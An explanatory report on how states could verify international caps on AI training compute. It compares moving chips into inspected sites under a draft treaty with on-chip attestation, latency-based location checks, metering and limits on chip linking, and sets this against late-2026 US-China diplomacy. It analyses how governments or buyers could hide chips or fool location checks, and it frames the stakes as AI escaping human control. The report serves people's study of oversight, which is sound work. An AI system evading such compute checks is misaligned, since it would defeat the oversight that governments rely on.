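# Verifying AI Compute with Inspected Sites for Large Clusters and Tracking for Dispersed Chips

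## What is to be verified and why cluster size matters

Developers train a large AI model by running enormous numbers of calculations on data, usually with thousands of specialised processors that work together for weeks or months. Some researchers, and lately some developers, think governments may need to agree to limit this training, because the resulting systems could help people build weapons or could slip out of human control. As in arms control, rivals who made such an agreement would each want to know that the other was keeping its word. Verification means the procedures for checking this. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, credit new ways of checking missiles late in the Cold War with widening the range of possible deals, up to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987.

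AI verification is a young field. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) found only a handful of papers from 2023 to 2025 that dealt explicitly with verifying rules on the most advanced models. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after about five years of serious work.

### The political setting in late 2026

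In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on the technology and rules for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They included OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive. Zvi Mowshowitz stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted to have the means of slowing down ready and were not calling for a slowdown now. A day after publication, he counted 1,224 names, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the text.

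The theme came back in September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on pacing the frontier. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces the reply of OpenAI's Sam Altman, who agreed and promised independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Such evaluators can examine a company that invites them in, but they cannot tell the US government what a Chinese data centre is computing, or the Chinese government what an American one is.

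Talks between the two governments began to take shape in the same month. The White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the Chinese foreign ministry described a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The analysts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a system for the two countries to notify each other of accidents, but not comprehensive governance. One of them, the former US official Chris McGuire, thought the September results might already be close to the most that the relationship would allow.

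Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks, according to the Chinese state outlet Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Both sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times (*Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). Neither Bessent's remarks nor the reported Chinese readout mentions limits on training or inspections of data centres. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on Chinese access to advanced chips, including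 chips that Chinese users rent abroad. The presidents are due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

So nobody is negotiating the regimes that the following sections compare. There is only a request from inside the industry for such tools, and a diplomatic channel that could one day carry a proposal.

### Why chips, and what a compute cap limits

Training an AI model takes data, algorithms and computing power (compute). Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide. Compute comes from AI chips, processors specialised for training or running AI models, which are physical objects that someone has to manufacture, ship, house and power. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives five reasons for basing verification on compute: advanced AI needs a lot of it, large installations are hard to hide, suppliers can withhold chips, inspectors can count them,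 and few firms make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

Baker and his co-authors considered tracking electricity, data or code instead of chips. Electricity has so many other uses that accounting for it would mean prying into much more than AI, and data and code are hard to track because they take up almost no space when stored. Chips have neither problem, and they are expensive enough to be worth tracking. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the price of 16 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, at about $500,000 in 2025. At about $31,000 each, ten thousand would cost over $300 million.

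The 90% figure makes the argument from concentration look stronger than it is, at least for a deal between the United States and China. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the H200 chips that Washington allows it to buy, because it is building up its own chip industry. He thinks that industry is many years behind, but a verifier would still have two supply chains to watch, one of them entirely inside the territory of a party under inspection.

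Since chips differ in speed, proposals usually measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, so a chip with twice the capacity of an H100 counts as two. They measure the work done in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on a computer. A compute cap is an agreed limit on the total FLOP that a developer may use to train a model. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, would forbid training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. By the estimates they cite, training two models already released, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took roughly four and five times the $10^{24}$ FLOP limit, respectively.

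Such a cap does not limit how many chips a country may own, and it only indirectly limits what a model can do. Algorithms improve, so a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP yields a better model each year. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and would also restrict research on algorithms. Other rules are possible. Baker and colleagues, for example, consider requiring developers to test a model for dangerous capabilities before deploying it widely. Whatever the rule, the verifier has to find out what ran on which chips.

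### From a cap to a number of chips

Treaty drafters would write the cap in FLOP, while inspectors would see machines. One formula connects them:

$$\text{training time} = \frac{\text{total FLOP}}{\text{number of chips} \times \text{FLOP per second per chip} \times \text{utilisation}}$$

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that a training run achieves. The rest is lost while the chip waits for data and for other chips. Scher and colleagues assume 50% when they estimate training costs. An H100 performs about $10^{15}$ FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. A thousand of them at 50% utilisation therefore deliver $5 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP per second and reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in two million seconds, or about 23 days. A hundred H100s would need about 230 days.

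A cluster is a set of AI chips networked so that they can work on one task. Cluster size matters mainly because a larger cluster can break the cap sooner, which leaves less time for anyone to notice. A small enough cluster would have to run for years to break the cap.

The cluster size that verification must cover depends on the cap, and the proposals differ widely. Baker and colleagues limit their framework to "large-scale" activity, meaning thousands of high-end chips in use over multiple months. Five thousand H100s running for three months at 50% utilisation produce about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, roughly twenty times what the draft treaty would allow. A verifier who looked only for activity on that scale would miss the thousand-chip, 23-day run. Baker and colleagues chose their scale to follow the most advanced models without intruding on smaller users, and they leave the exact threshold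 to policymakers. A verification method that works at their scale may still fail to enforce a stricter cap.

The formula also assumes that the chips can work together. Chips in different buildings or countries have to exchange intermediate results over slower links, and utilisation drops while they wait. Low-communication training methods reduce this penalty by having groups of chips exchange data only occasionally. Harack and colleagues pessimistically assume that the penalty will become minimal, and they conclude that verification must reach small data centres as well as large ones. Baker and colleagues allow for the same possibility in their definition of a cluster, which includes chips in many locations if a single entity controls them.

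### The two verification tasks

In Baker and colleagues' scheme, organisations with a lot of AI compute would first report confidentially which large clusters they own and what they use them for. A "Verifier" (a government or an international body) would then check the report of a "Prover" (a government or a company). It would check that declared compute is used as declared and within the rules, and that no large undeclared use exists. Baker and colleagues derived these two parts by adapting a framework of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

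A Verifier checking declared use must catch two kinds of cheating. A Prover might lie about the work, for instance by reporting that a cluster is answering customers' queries when it is training a new model. Or it might declare the work truthfully and hope that nobody notices a violation, such as a forbidden category of biological data in the training set. The Verifier needs evidence that the computation took place as described, and then a test of whether it was allowed.

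To rule out undeclared use, the Verifier has to check whether the Prover is running secret work on known clusters, and whether it has clusters, or large scattered collections of chips, that the Verifier doesn't know about. For known clusters, the usual idea is compute accounting. In the version described by Scher and Thiergart (2024) in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, the Verifier confirms the entries, and together they show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

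A strict cap would be demanding to verify. The 23-day run above uses about 560,000 chip-hours. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so the Verifier would have to account for more than 92% of them to exclude such a run. If the Prover spread the same run over a year, it would take up less than 1% of the site's hours for that year. Baker and colleagues warn that methods based on random sampling and approximation may not distinguish small violations from noise, which is one reason they limit themselves to large-scale use.

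Hidden clusters are a different problem because there is no register to check. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory onwards and rely little on finding secret data centres. They argue that such data centres may be hard to detect and that several ordinary ones could work together as one, whereas the chip supply chain is narrow.

The two tasks depend on each other. A Prover who wants to cheat will choose the route where it is least likely to be caught, so a regime detects violations about as well as its weakest check does. Perfect accounting at every known data centre achieves little if ten thousand chips sit unrecorded in a warehouse. The Prover can also combine routes, taking some unaccounted-for computing hours from a known cluster and the rest from a hidden one. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing a margin for this, such as setting each check's threshold at half the amount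 the agreement is meant to catch.

### Three views on where to put the controls

Inspectors can do much of this work in person if they know where the chips are. A declared site is a facility that its owner has reported to the other parties and opened to their inspection and monitoring. Consolidation means bringing chips into declared sites, either by moving them there or by declaring the building they are already in.

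Dispersed chips are those outside declared sites. The main alternative to visiting them is attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by a chip about its identity or state. The chip signs with a secret key built into its hardware, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm which chip produced the message. On-chip mechanisms, which are functions of the chip or its firmware that report on it or restrict it, can use such messages to report what software a chip is running, or roughly where it is, based on how fast it answers a trusted server. These reports can be trusted only if the owner cannot extract the key. Scher and Thiergart consider key extraction the main security issue for location reports, since someone who had the key could fake them.

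From these materials come three positions:

- Inspected sites for nearly all chips: Scher and colleagues' draft would prohibit anyone from keeping more than a very small group, 16 H100-equivalents, outside monitored facilities.
- On-chip controls wherever the chips are: owners keep their hardware in place, and the chips themselves supply the evidence or refuse forbidden work.
- A two-tier regime: the parties agree a dividing line, a cluster size above which chips must be in declared sites, and rely on attestation and location checks to track the dispersed chips below it.

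## The case for moving nearly all AI chips into inspected sites

The fullest version of this plan is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues, of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, published in November 2025. Its fifteen articles each come with notes on their reasoning and precedents. The team says it includes neither policymakers nor experts in international law, and it offers most of the numbers as best guesses for negotiators to revise. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, is a shorter account.

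The plan aims to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which it defines as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows how much training would produce one, so the plan sets the compute cap low. Much of its severity comes from the requirement that no breakout happen anywhere, since a regime that caught most cheats would not be enough.

If every sizeable cluster were in a site that inspectors could enter, a developer trying to cheat would have to train under inspection, build a hidden cluster, or use so few chips that the run would take years. A hidden cluster would be a violation whatever it computed, so inspectors who found one would not need to work out what it had been used for, which might be impossible if the owner had wiped the machines.

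### Which clusters count, and who checks them

Article V covers any set of AI chips with a combined capacity above 16 H100-equivalents. This threshold was chosen partly because 16 H100s would need about two years to exceed the cap. Chips count as a set if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together on a task over any network. Article V would therefore cover three servers with eight H100s each in one building.

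The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus and could admit other members. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would keep the registers, choose the inspection methods and coordinate the inspectors. An earlier version on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a 2025 book about superintelligence, gave an international agency a larger role in verification. In the November draft, each of the two governments runs its own verification programme, and the technical body must pass on everything it learns, unfiltered. This seems more realistic, since governments that distrust each other would probably distrust a common agency too.

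### From the factory to the inspected site

Once the agreement took effect, each government would have 120 days to find every covered cluster in its territory, list it and bring it into a declared site. Owners could not avoid this by splitting a cluster into smaller lots. Governments would order owners to report their chips, then compare the reports with the sales records of chipmakers, server builders and distributors. Satellite images and electricity data would help find the biggest sites, since 100,000 H100s at 700 watts each draw 70 megawatts before cooling.

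Scher and colleagues expect governments to locate large data centres within days or weeks, and think intelligence agencies could probably find sites as small as 10,000 H100-equivalents. For smaller sites, they rely on domestic authorities, with foreign inspectors watching the process. They acknowledge that a government could sabotage its own search. To guard against this, they propose intelligence gathering by the other parties, asylum for whistleblowers, and challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to places that one party suspects. The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours and would receive at most 20 such visits a year.

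The voting rule weakens this defence. The Executive Council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus, and the United States and China both sit on it, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. A veto would make the other side more suspicious, but it would still keep the inspectors out.

Within the same 120 days, each government would also submit a register of its covered clusters, listing the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. Governments would update the register at least every 90 days. Because chips could be moved between updates, governments would also have to announce any planned transfer of AI chips at least 14 days ahead. The technical body would have to approve the transfer, and inspectors could watch it. Broken and surplus chips would count as working until the technical body certified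 their destruction, so an owner could not hide chips by reporting them as scrap.

Article VI covers new chips. Inspectors would start at the factories that make the processors and the high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies the processors with data. They would follow the chips through testing, packaging, assembly and sale until their installation at a declared site. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

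Member countries could normally sell chips to one another but not to non-members. Selling chipmaking equipment, even to another member, would need the Executive Council's consensus, because a factory could keep supplying a country with chips long after it left the agreement, whereas chips are useful for only a few years. The Council could also limit annual chip production to stop a country from stockpiling before it withdrew.

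This part of the plan depends on only a few firms being able to make advanced chips. Besides TSMC's large share, the authors point out that ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to print the most advanced circuits, and that two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. In their earlier notes on *If Anyone Builds It*, they described this supply chain as relatively easy to monitor and hard to copy in secret. In the later version they added that China has an emerging supply chain of its own, though they still think monitoring is feasible.

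### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors cannot determine what a cluster is computing from its location alone. Under Article VII, owners would accept continuous on-site verification, which could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power use, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare their work, and inspectors could rerun samples of it to check that the results match.

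Developers who wanted to train a model using between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP would have to submit the training code and give supervised access to the data. They could begin only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had both approved in writing.

The technical body could also restrict the hardware. With the algorithms of 2025, training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one (inference). If inspectors allowed only slow cables between the chips, a site could keep running models for users but could not train them effectively. Training methods that need less communication between chips would weaken this safeguard. Scher and colleagues would restrict research on distributed methods that could help developers train outside monitored sites.

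If the technical body could not get enough assurance about a cluster, the owner would have to switch it off, and inspectors would keep checking that it stayed off. This is one of the plan's main strengths, because inspectors on site can confirm that a machine is off even when they cannot tell what it would compute if it were on. The rule could also be expensive, since the plan describes research on AI verification as "nascent" and owners might have to leave many chips idle in the first years.

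They are less sure about monitoring inference. In August 2025 they judged that watching for new training was enough, because existing models were not obviously capable enough for their everyday use to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That judgment is now more than a year old. They warned that verification would become harder, and perhaps impossible, if models kept improving before an agreement took effect.

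### What moves and what stays

Most AI chips would not have to move, because data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay in place, under private ownership, once they had the necessary security and monitoring equipment. If inspectors could not secure a building, its owner would have to move the chips to another site. The authors expect to secure most of the world's computing capacity quickly because relatively few large facilities hold the vast majority of AI chips.

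Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move into a manageable number of sites. Owners would still own their chips and would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do with rented chips. For clusters between 1,000 and 10,000 H100-equivalents, Scher and colleagues give no general rule about which ones must move.

The physical disruption of moving chips would fall mainly on smaller owners, such as a university department with a hundred H100s in its basement. Scher and colleagues don't think remote access would be too great a burden. They suggest that governments could buy the chips or offer subsidised electricity to owners who cooperate. The US government could seize chips through eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes with compensation. The receiving sites might need new buildings and power supplies, which would be hard to finish within 120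 days.

Armies and intelligence agencies would also object, because some of their data centres exceed the 16-chip threshold despite doing no AI work, and they would not want foreign inspectors inside. The draft allows different methods for different sites, so a sensitive facility could have more automated monitoring and fewer visitors. Scher and colleagues admit that other parties might see this as unfair. This arrangement would also give inspectors less access to some of the places where a government could most easily hide a secret project.

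### Why not leave the chips where they are?

Scher and colleagues list on-chip mechanisms in Article VII among the methods inspectors may use, including functions that would let the Executive Council disable chips remotely. They also accept that consolidation "might not be strictly necessary" if parties had another reliable way to monitor chips. But they think consolidation is currently the only feasible option short of destroying the existing stock, because today's chips aren't secure enough against a government that wants to break their protections. Better protection would take years to develop and install.

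They also argue that remote methods depend on knowing where the chips are. Current chips would need new firmware before they could report their location, and an owner could refuse to install it. Nobody could visit the owner to insist without knowing who has the chips. Adding on-chip controls to existing hardware would therefore require finding it first, which is also the hardest part of consolidation.

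This argument is strongest for chips already sold. Manufacturers could build the controls into new chips, which will soon outnumber old ones. The paper responds that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. It estimates that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and that 100,000 H100s working together would exceed the cap in under three hours. A monitoring system that covered 95% of the world's chips could still miss that many.

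Even so, they think firmware-based tracking could help against private owners and smugglers, who have fewer resources than a government. In the 2026 conference version of the paper, Scher and colleagues still have inspectors begin with physical access to the chips, while the coalition develops on-chip mechanisms that could later reduce the number of inspections and allow more kinds of use.

### Easier to watch and easier to shut down

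Scher and colleagues also want chips in known places so that other governments can act if the agreement fails. They call this limiting breakout, where breakout means an attempt by one party to build superintelligence before anyone else can stop it. If a country expelled the inspectors, the others would know which buildings held its chips. They could impose sanctions first and, as a last resort, sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware under Article XII. Scher and colleagues expect this threat to discourage cheating.

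The same feature could make governments reluctant to sign. Countries would have to give their main rival a register of every large cluster and its location, which would also serve as a list of targets. The draft doesn't require sites to be away from cities, on the grounds that an attacker could probably disable a data centre without much collateral damage and that many data centres already stand near cities, but residents might still worry.

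Consolidation also leaves the chips in working order. The authors estimate that a site with 10,000 H100s would pass the cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP little more than a day after its owner threw out the inspectors. Building superintelligence would take longer than breaking the cap, so other governments would have more time than that to respond, but nobody knows how much more. The authors think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments instead destroyed the existing chips and closed the factories. They chose to keep the chips because they are useful for safe purposes, such as running existing AI models, and they accept the shorter warning time in exchange.

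### The arms-control precedents

Scher and colleagues cite a precedent for nearly every step:

- **Declaring what each side has.** Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the powers listed their large warships by tonnage and agreed to notify one another when they replaced them. Under START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their declared weapons.
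- **Keeping controlled items apart.** START I also barred the parties from placing intercontinental missiles at space-launch facilities. The authors cite this in support of keeping AI chips away from unrelated computers, though they concede that this separation isn't strictly necessary.
- **Inspecting declared sites.** START I involved hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. Countries declared 97 production facilities under the Chemical Weapons Convention and have verifiably destroyed most of them. The convention also supplied the model for challenge inspections.
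- **Watching factories.** Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors monitored former missile factories for thirteen years and could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, vehicles that were large enough to carry a missile.
- **Monitoring continuously.** The International Atomic Energy Agency oversees more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals. For private businesses, the authors point to American nuclear power plants, where the government stations two resident inspectors at each one.

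In these examples, rival governments accepted registers, foreign inspectors and permanent cameras, which makes it harder to dismiss the plan as unprecedented. The examples are weaker evidence that the same methods would work for chips. An inspector can recognise a missile from its size, but a chip's function is hard to judge from its appearance, according to the proposal itself. The missile treaty's factory inspectors also stayed outside the buildings. At a data centre, measurements from outside would give some clues, but reasonable assurance would probably require inspectors, cameras or on-chip mechanisms inside.

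Nuclear safeguards are the closest precedent, because they also allow peaceful use of something that could be dangerous. But they did not stop India, Pakistan and Israel from acquiring nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, or North Korea from leaving the treaty and acquiring them. The treaty can still count as a success, because there would probably be more nuclear states without it. Scher and colleagues want an agreement that stops everyone, and none of their precedents has done that.

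### What stays outside

Even this plan would leave some AI chips outside declared sites. Anyone could keep a set within the 16-chip limit at home or in an office without monitoring. Owners would be barred from networking several such sets, rotating chips between locations to avoid inspection, or using them for prohibited training. Governments would make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent and to detect anyone assembling a larger cluster.

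The authors considered a stricter rule requiring governments to register and track every such chip and sale. They left it out because they expect few loose chips to remain once governments have catalogued the larger clusters, and because whistleblowers could report new ones. They would also let the technical body lower the threshold, perhaps to eight H100-equivalents.

"Reasonable efforts" might not be enough against a careful buyer, who could spread 1,000 H100s over 63 addresses with no more than 16 at each. If the chips worked together over the internet, they would count as a covered cluster and the owner would be breaking the agreement. But inspectors don't visit sites that small, so the only warning might be a pattern in the sales records, which the buyer could obscure by using 63 different names.

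Scher and colleagues would answer that such a buyer needs sellers and accomplices, any of whom might talk, and that the draft restricts research on training methods suited to scattered chips. Still, they are relying on ordinary policing, which would not help if the buyer were the country's own government.

### Starting with the largest clusters

The 120-day deadline is the same for a cluster of 100 chips as for one of 100,000. In their notes, Scher and colleagues describe a staged variant. In the first 10 days, governments would declare and consolidate all data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents. In the following 30 days they would do the same for those above 10,000, and then continue to smaller ones. The largest sites come first because they are the easiest to find and can break the cap soonest. This order would also give intelligence agencies time to improve their methods before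 looking for the small ones. Scher and colleagues compare this with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, whose negotiators left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect.

An appendix to the draft has a more detailed timetable. The estimates in the table below assume 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 runs about twice as fast as the 16-bit arithmetic used in the 23-day example above.

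| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP | Expected registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 days | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 11.7 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 731 days | Year 2 |

Governments would work down from clusters of 10,000 chips, registering each size at about the time it could first finish a prohibited run. This order is sensible, but the timing conflicts with Article V, which gives governments 120 days to register every cluster above 16 chips. If the timetable is realistic, governments acting in good faith would miss that deadline for the smallest clusters by more than a year, and their rivals would struggle to tell whether they were slow or dishonest.

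The authors worry that stages give states more opportunities to hide chips and set up secret data centres. A government that knew inspectors would reach 1,000-chip clusters only after the big sites could use the interval to break up a cluster large enough to require registration and scatter its chips. To reduce this risk, the authors want authorities to be tracking clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the agreement enters into force.

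The political run-up could create a much longer interval. Scher and colleagues imagine the United States and China starting with joint declarations and limited information about their hardware, then adding secure communication channels and annual confidential disclosures of data centre locations. Only later would the two countries negotiate consolidation and test ways of verifying chip use. The incident channel announced in September 2026 would come early in that sequence. Scher and colleagues suspect that no large secret state-run AI facilities exist yet, but they expect governments to have more reason to build them as they come to see what superintelligence could mean for their security. In the meantime they ask governments not to build covert data centres, though until inspections began, other countries could check only through their own intelligence services.

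## The case for governing chips where they are

Supporters of on-chip mechanisms would let a university keep its hundred H100s on campus. A verifier would query the chips over the internet, and in the stronger versions the chips would stop working if the owner broke the rules.

### How a chip proves its identity

A remote verifier needs to know that an answer comes from one particular, genuine chip. Attestation provides this, and the other functions in this section depend on it. It starts during manufacture, when Nvidia fuses a secret key into each H100 and issues a certificate for the matching public key. A check then has four steps:

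1. The verifier sends the chip a random number that nobody has used before, called a challenge.
2. The chip computes a short digital summary of the firmware it is running, puts it in a report with the random number, and signs the report with its secret key.
3. The verifier uses the public key to confirm the signature, and the certificate to confirm that the key belongs to a real Nvidia chip.
4. The verifier compares the firmware summary with reference values that Nvidia publishes. A mismatch means that someone has changed the firmware.

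The random number matters because an owner could otherwise record one good answer and replay it after selling the chip.

Attestation is already a commercial product, offered as part of confidential computing, which lets cloud customers keep their data hidden from the company that runs the servers. Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, engineers at Intel and Nvidia, describe an Nvidia service that carries out the last two steps and returns a signed result. Intel (2026) says its own service can attest several H100s or B200s together with the virtual machine that uses them. That is still far from attesting a training run across thousands of chips. According to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, some of the company's network cards and switches can also attest, which could one day help a verifier see how chips are connected.

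A signed report identifies the chip and its firmware, but not the model the chip is training. It is useful for arms control because a verifier who trusts the firmware can also trust what it reports, such as a count of operations. All of this depends on the signing key staying secret.

### From reply time to distance

A chip that can sign messages still needs a way to determine its location, and GPS is a poor one. Researchers have faked GPS signals with equipment costing about $200, and real signals often don't reach the inside of a data centre. In *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), Brass and Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommend instead timing how long the chip takes to reply to a message.

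A trusted server at a known place, which they call a landmark, sends the chip a challenge and starts a clock. The chip signs the challenge and sends it back. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, so the chip doesn't need a clock of its own. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. This sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server:

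$$\text{maximum distance (km)} = \frac{\text{round-trip time (ms)}}{2} \times 200$$

If a chip's signed reply reaches the verifier 10 milliseconds after its request, the chip is within 1,000 km, because a signal in fibre can travel at most 2,000 km in that time and has to go out and back. The chip may be much closer, because internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues. The 10 milliseconds also include the time the chip takes to sign. If signing took 2 milliseconds, the chip would be within 800 km, but the verifier could subtract that time only if the owner had no way to make the chip sign faster.

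One server gives a circle on the map. Several servers give several circles, and the chip must be where they overlap.

IAPS works through a case with a server in Osaka. A signal from a data centre in Tokyo takes 4.665 milliseconds one way, so the chip is within 933 km of Tokyo, which rules out China. That circle includes part of North Korea, though Brass and Aarne think a signal from there could hardly reach Osaka in under 5 milliseconds. If the buyer has secretly moved the chip to Shanghai, the signal takes 24.24 milliseconds and the radius grows to 4,848 km. This doesn't prove that the chip is in China, but the owner can't prove that it is in Japan either, so an investigation can start.

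### Why an owner can add delay but not remove it

An owner can easily delay a chip's reply by holding it back or sending it over a longer route, but this only makes the chip look farther from the server. A verifier can therefore set a time limit and treat every chip that misses it as unaccounted for, so an owner who has to show that a chip is outside a forbidden country gains nothing by delaying the reply. Delays do more harm when the verifier wants to know exactly where a chip is, because they widen the area in which it could be.

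To make a chip look closer, its owner has to make the reply arrive sooner, and the speed of light limits how much sooner. Light in a perfectly straight fibre would take 6.8 milliseconds to travel the roughly 1,360 km from Shanghai to Osaka. An owner who rented a private line could cut much of the 24 milliseconds that ordinary traffic takes, but would still miss a 5-millisecond limit.

A radio or laser link through the air could in theory take 4.5 milliseconds, because light travels faster in air than in glass. Brass and Aarne suggest that verifiers could guard against this by using the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which no signal can exceed. But the circle for the honest chip in Tokyo would then have a radius of 1,400 km and include Shanghai, so the Osaka server could no longer clear the chip. Based on some experiments with real connection times, they expect this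 stricter calculation might fail to clear honest chips more than half the time.

### How many servers, and where

A server in Tokyo would solve that problem. Under IAPS's rule, a server can clear a chip if the chip's maximum possible distance from the server is shorter than the server's distance from the nearest forbidden territory. A few servers would be enough in Western Europe or South America, because forbidden territory is far away. In East Asia, each large city might need its own.

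Cable routes matter as much as geographic distance when choosing where to put a verification server. According to IAPS, a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava. By the formula, a chip that answers in 356 milliseconds is within 35,600 km of the server. No two points on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so that response time doesn't rule out any location.

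An unsigned outline, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, describes how a working system might run. The operators would rent servers from cloud companies and place them more densely near the borders of restricted countries. Each server would time the chip's reply about 20 times and keep the fastest result, since congestion can only add delay. The servers would also time one another to measure how delay relates to distance in practice, which gives tighter estimates than the speed of light alone. Those estimates are statistical, so the operators would repeat the check over hours or days before accusing anyone. Academic tests on ordinary internet servers suggest an accuracy of around 100 km, with 80 reference servers in Europe and 450 in the United States.

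Estimates of how many servers are needed, and what they would cost, have risen. In 2024, Brass and Aarne estimated that several dozen servers would be enough for export control and that the whole system would cost less than $1 million over several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) use the same range in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. The top of that range is only about the price of 400 H100s.

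The location check has reached the prototype stage. Transformer reports a successful demonstration on H100s with servers rented from Google, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing an optional version for customers. Public networks could also do part of the checking. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tests a server's claimed location with timings from a public network of measurement probes. It records each measurement's identifier, so anyone can fetch the data and repeat the calculation without trusting the authors. Rival governments would value that, since neither would want to rely on the other's servers.

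*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes a method meant to remove the need for a stored key. Tiny manufacturing differences make each chip run certain operations in a slightly different order. The verifier would record these patterns before sale and later have the chip reproduce one. On 24 of Nvidia's H200 chips, the method picked the right chip 98.8% of the time from one run, and every time from the better of two runs. However, each run took about 2.9 seconds, far longer than the few milliseconds a signal takes to travel. An owner who found a way to run the test 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of 2,900 km. Tee and Happel call the method a proof of concept and list speed-ups among the problems still to solve.

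Locating chips to within 100 km is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not to determine whether a thousand chips in greater London are in one building or in 63 offices. IAPS thinks detecting large clusters this way would be impractical unless chips could be located to an area no more than several kilometres across. So a treaty that limits clusters needs more than location data.

### Counting, linking and licensing

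In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe three further functions, which they discussed with specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy.

**Metering** means counting a chip's work, in arithmetic operations or in ticks of its internal clock, and signing the total. H100s already have counters for operations, memory traffic and power. But Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers them the weakest basis for metering against an owner who wants to cheat. The researcher James Petrie has proposed a stronger design, though nobody has shown a working prototype. It would spread up to 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, and together they would take up less than 1% of an H100.

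A meter counts the work of one chip, but a compute cap applies to a whole training run. If the meters on a thousand chips each record $10^{21}$ FLOP, the chips may have done a thousand small jobs or one job that reached the draft treaty's limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP. To tell the difference, the verifier has to know which chips worked together.

**Limits on linking** would use hardware to restrict how many chips can exchange data quickly. In one version, the manufacturer fixes a group of chips that can communicate quickly within the group but only slowly with anything outside it. In another, each chip checks the identity of its partners and blocks connections beyond a set number, which a regulator could raise or lower. Encryption could enforce either version, because a chip cannot use encrypted data from another chip without the right key. The H100 can encrypt its traffic with the server's main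 processor, but it lacks the hardware to encrypt its fast direct links to other H100s. Such limits would be less effective if developers learn to train well over slow connections.

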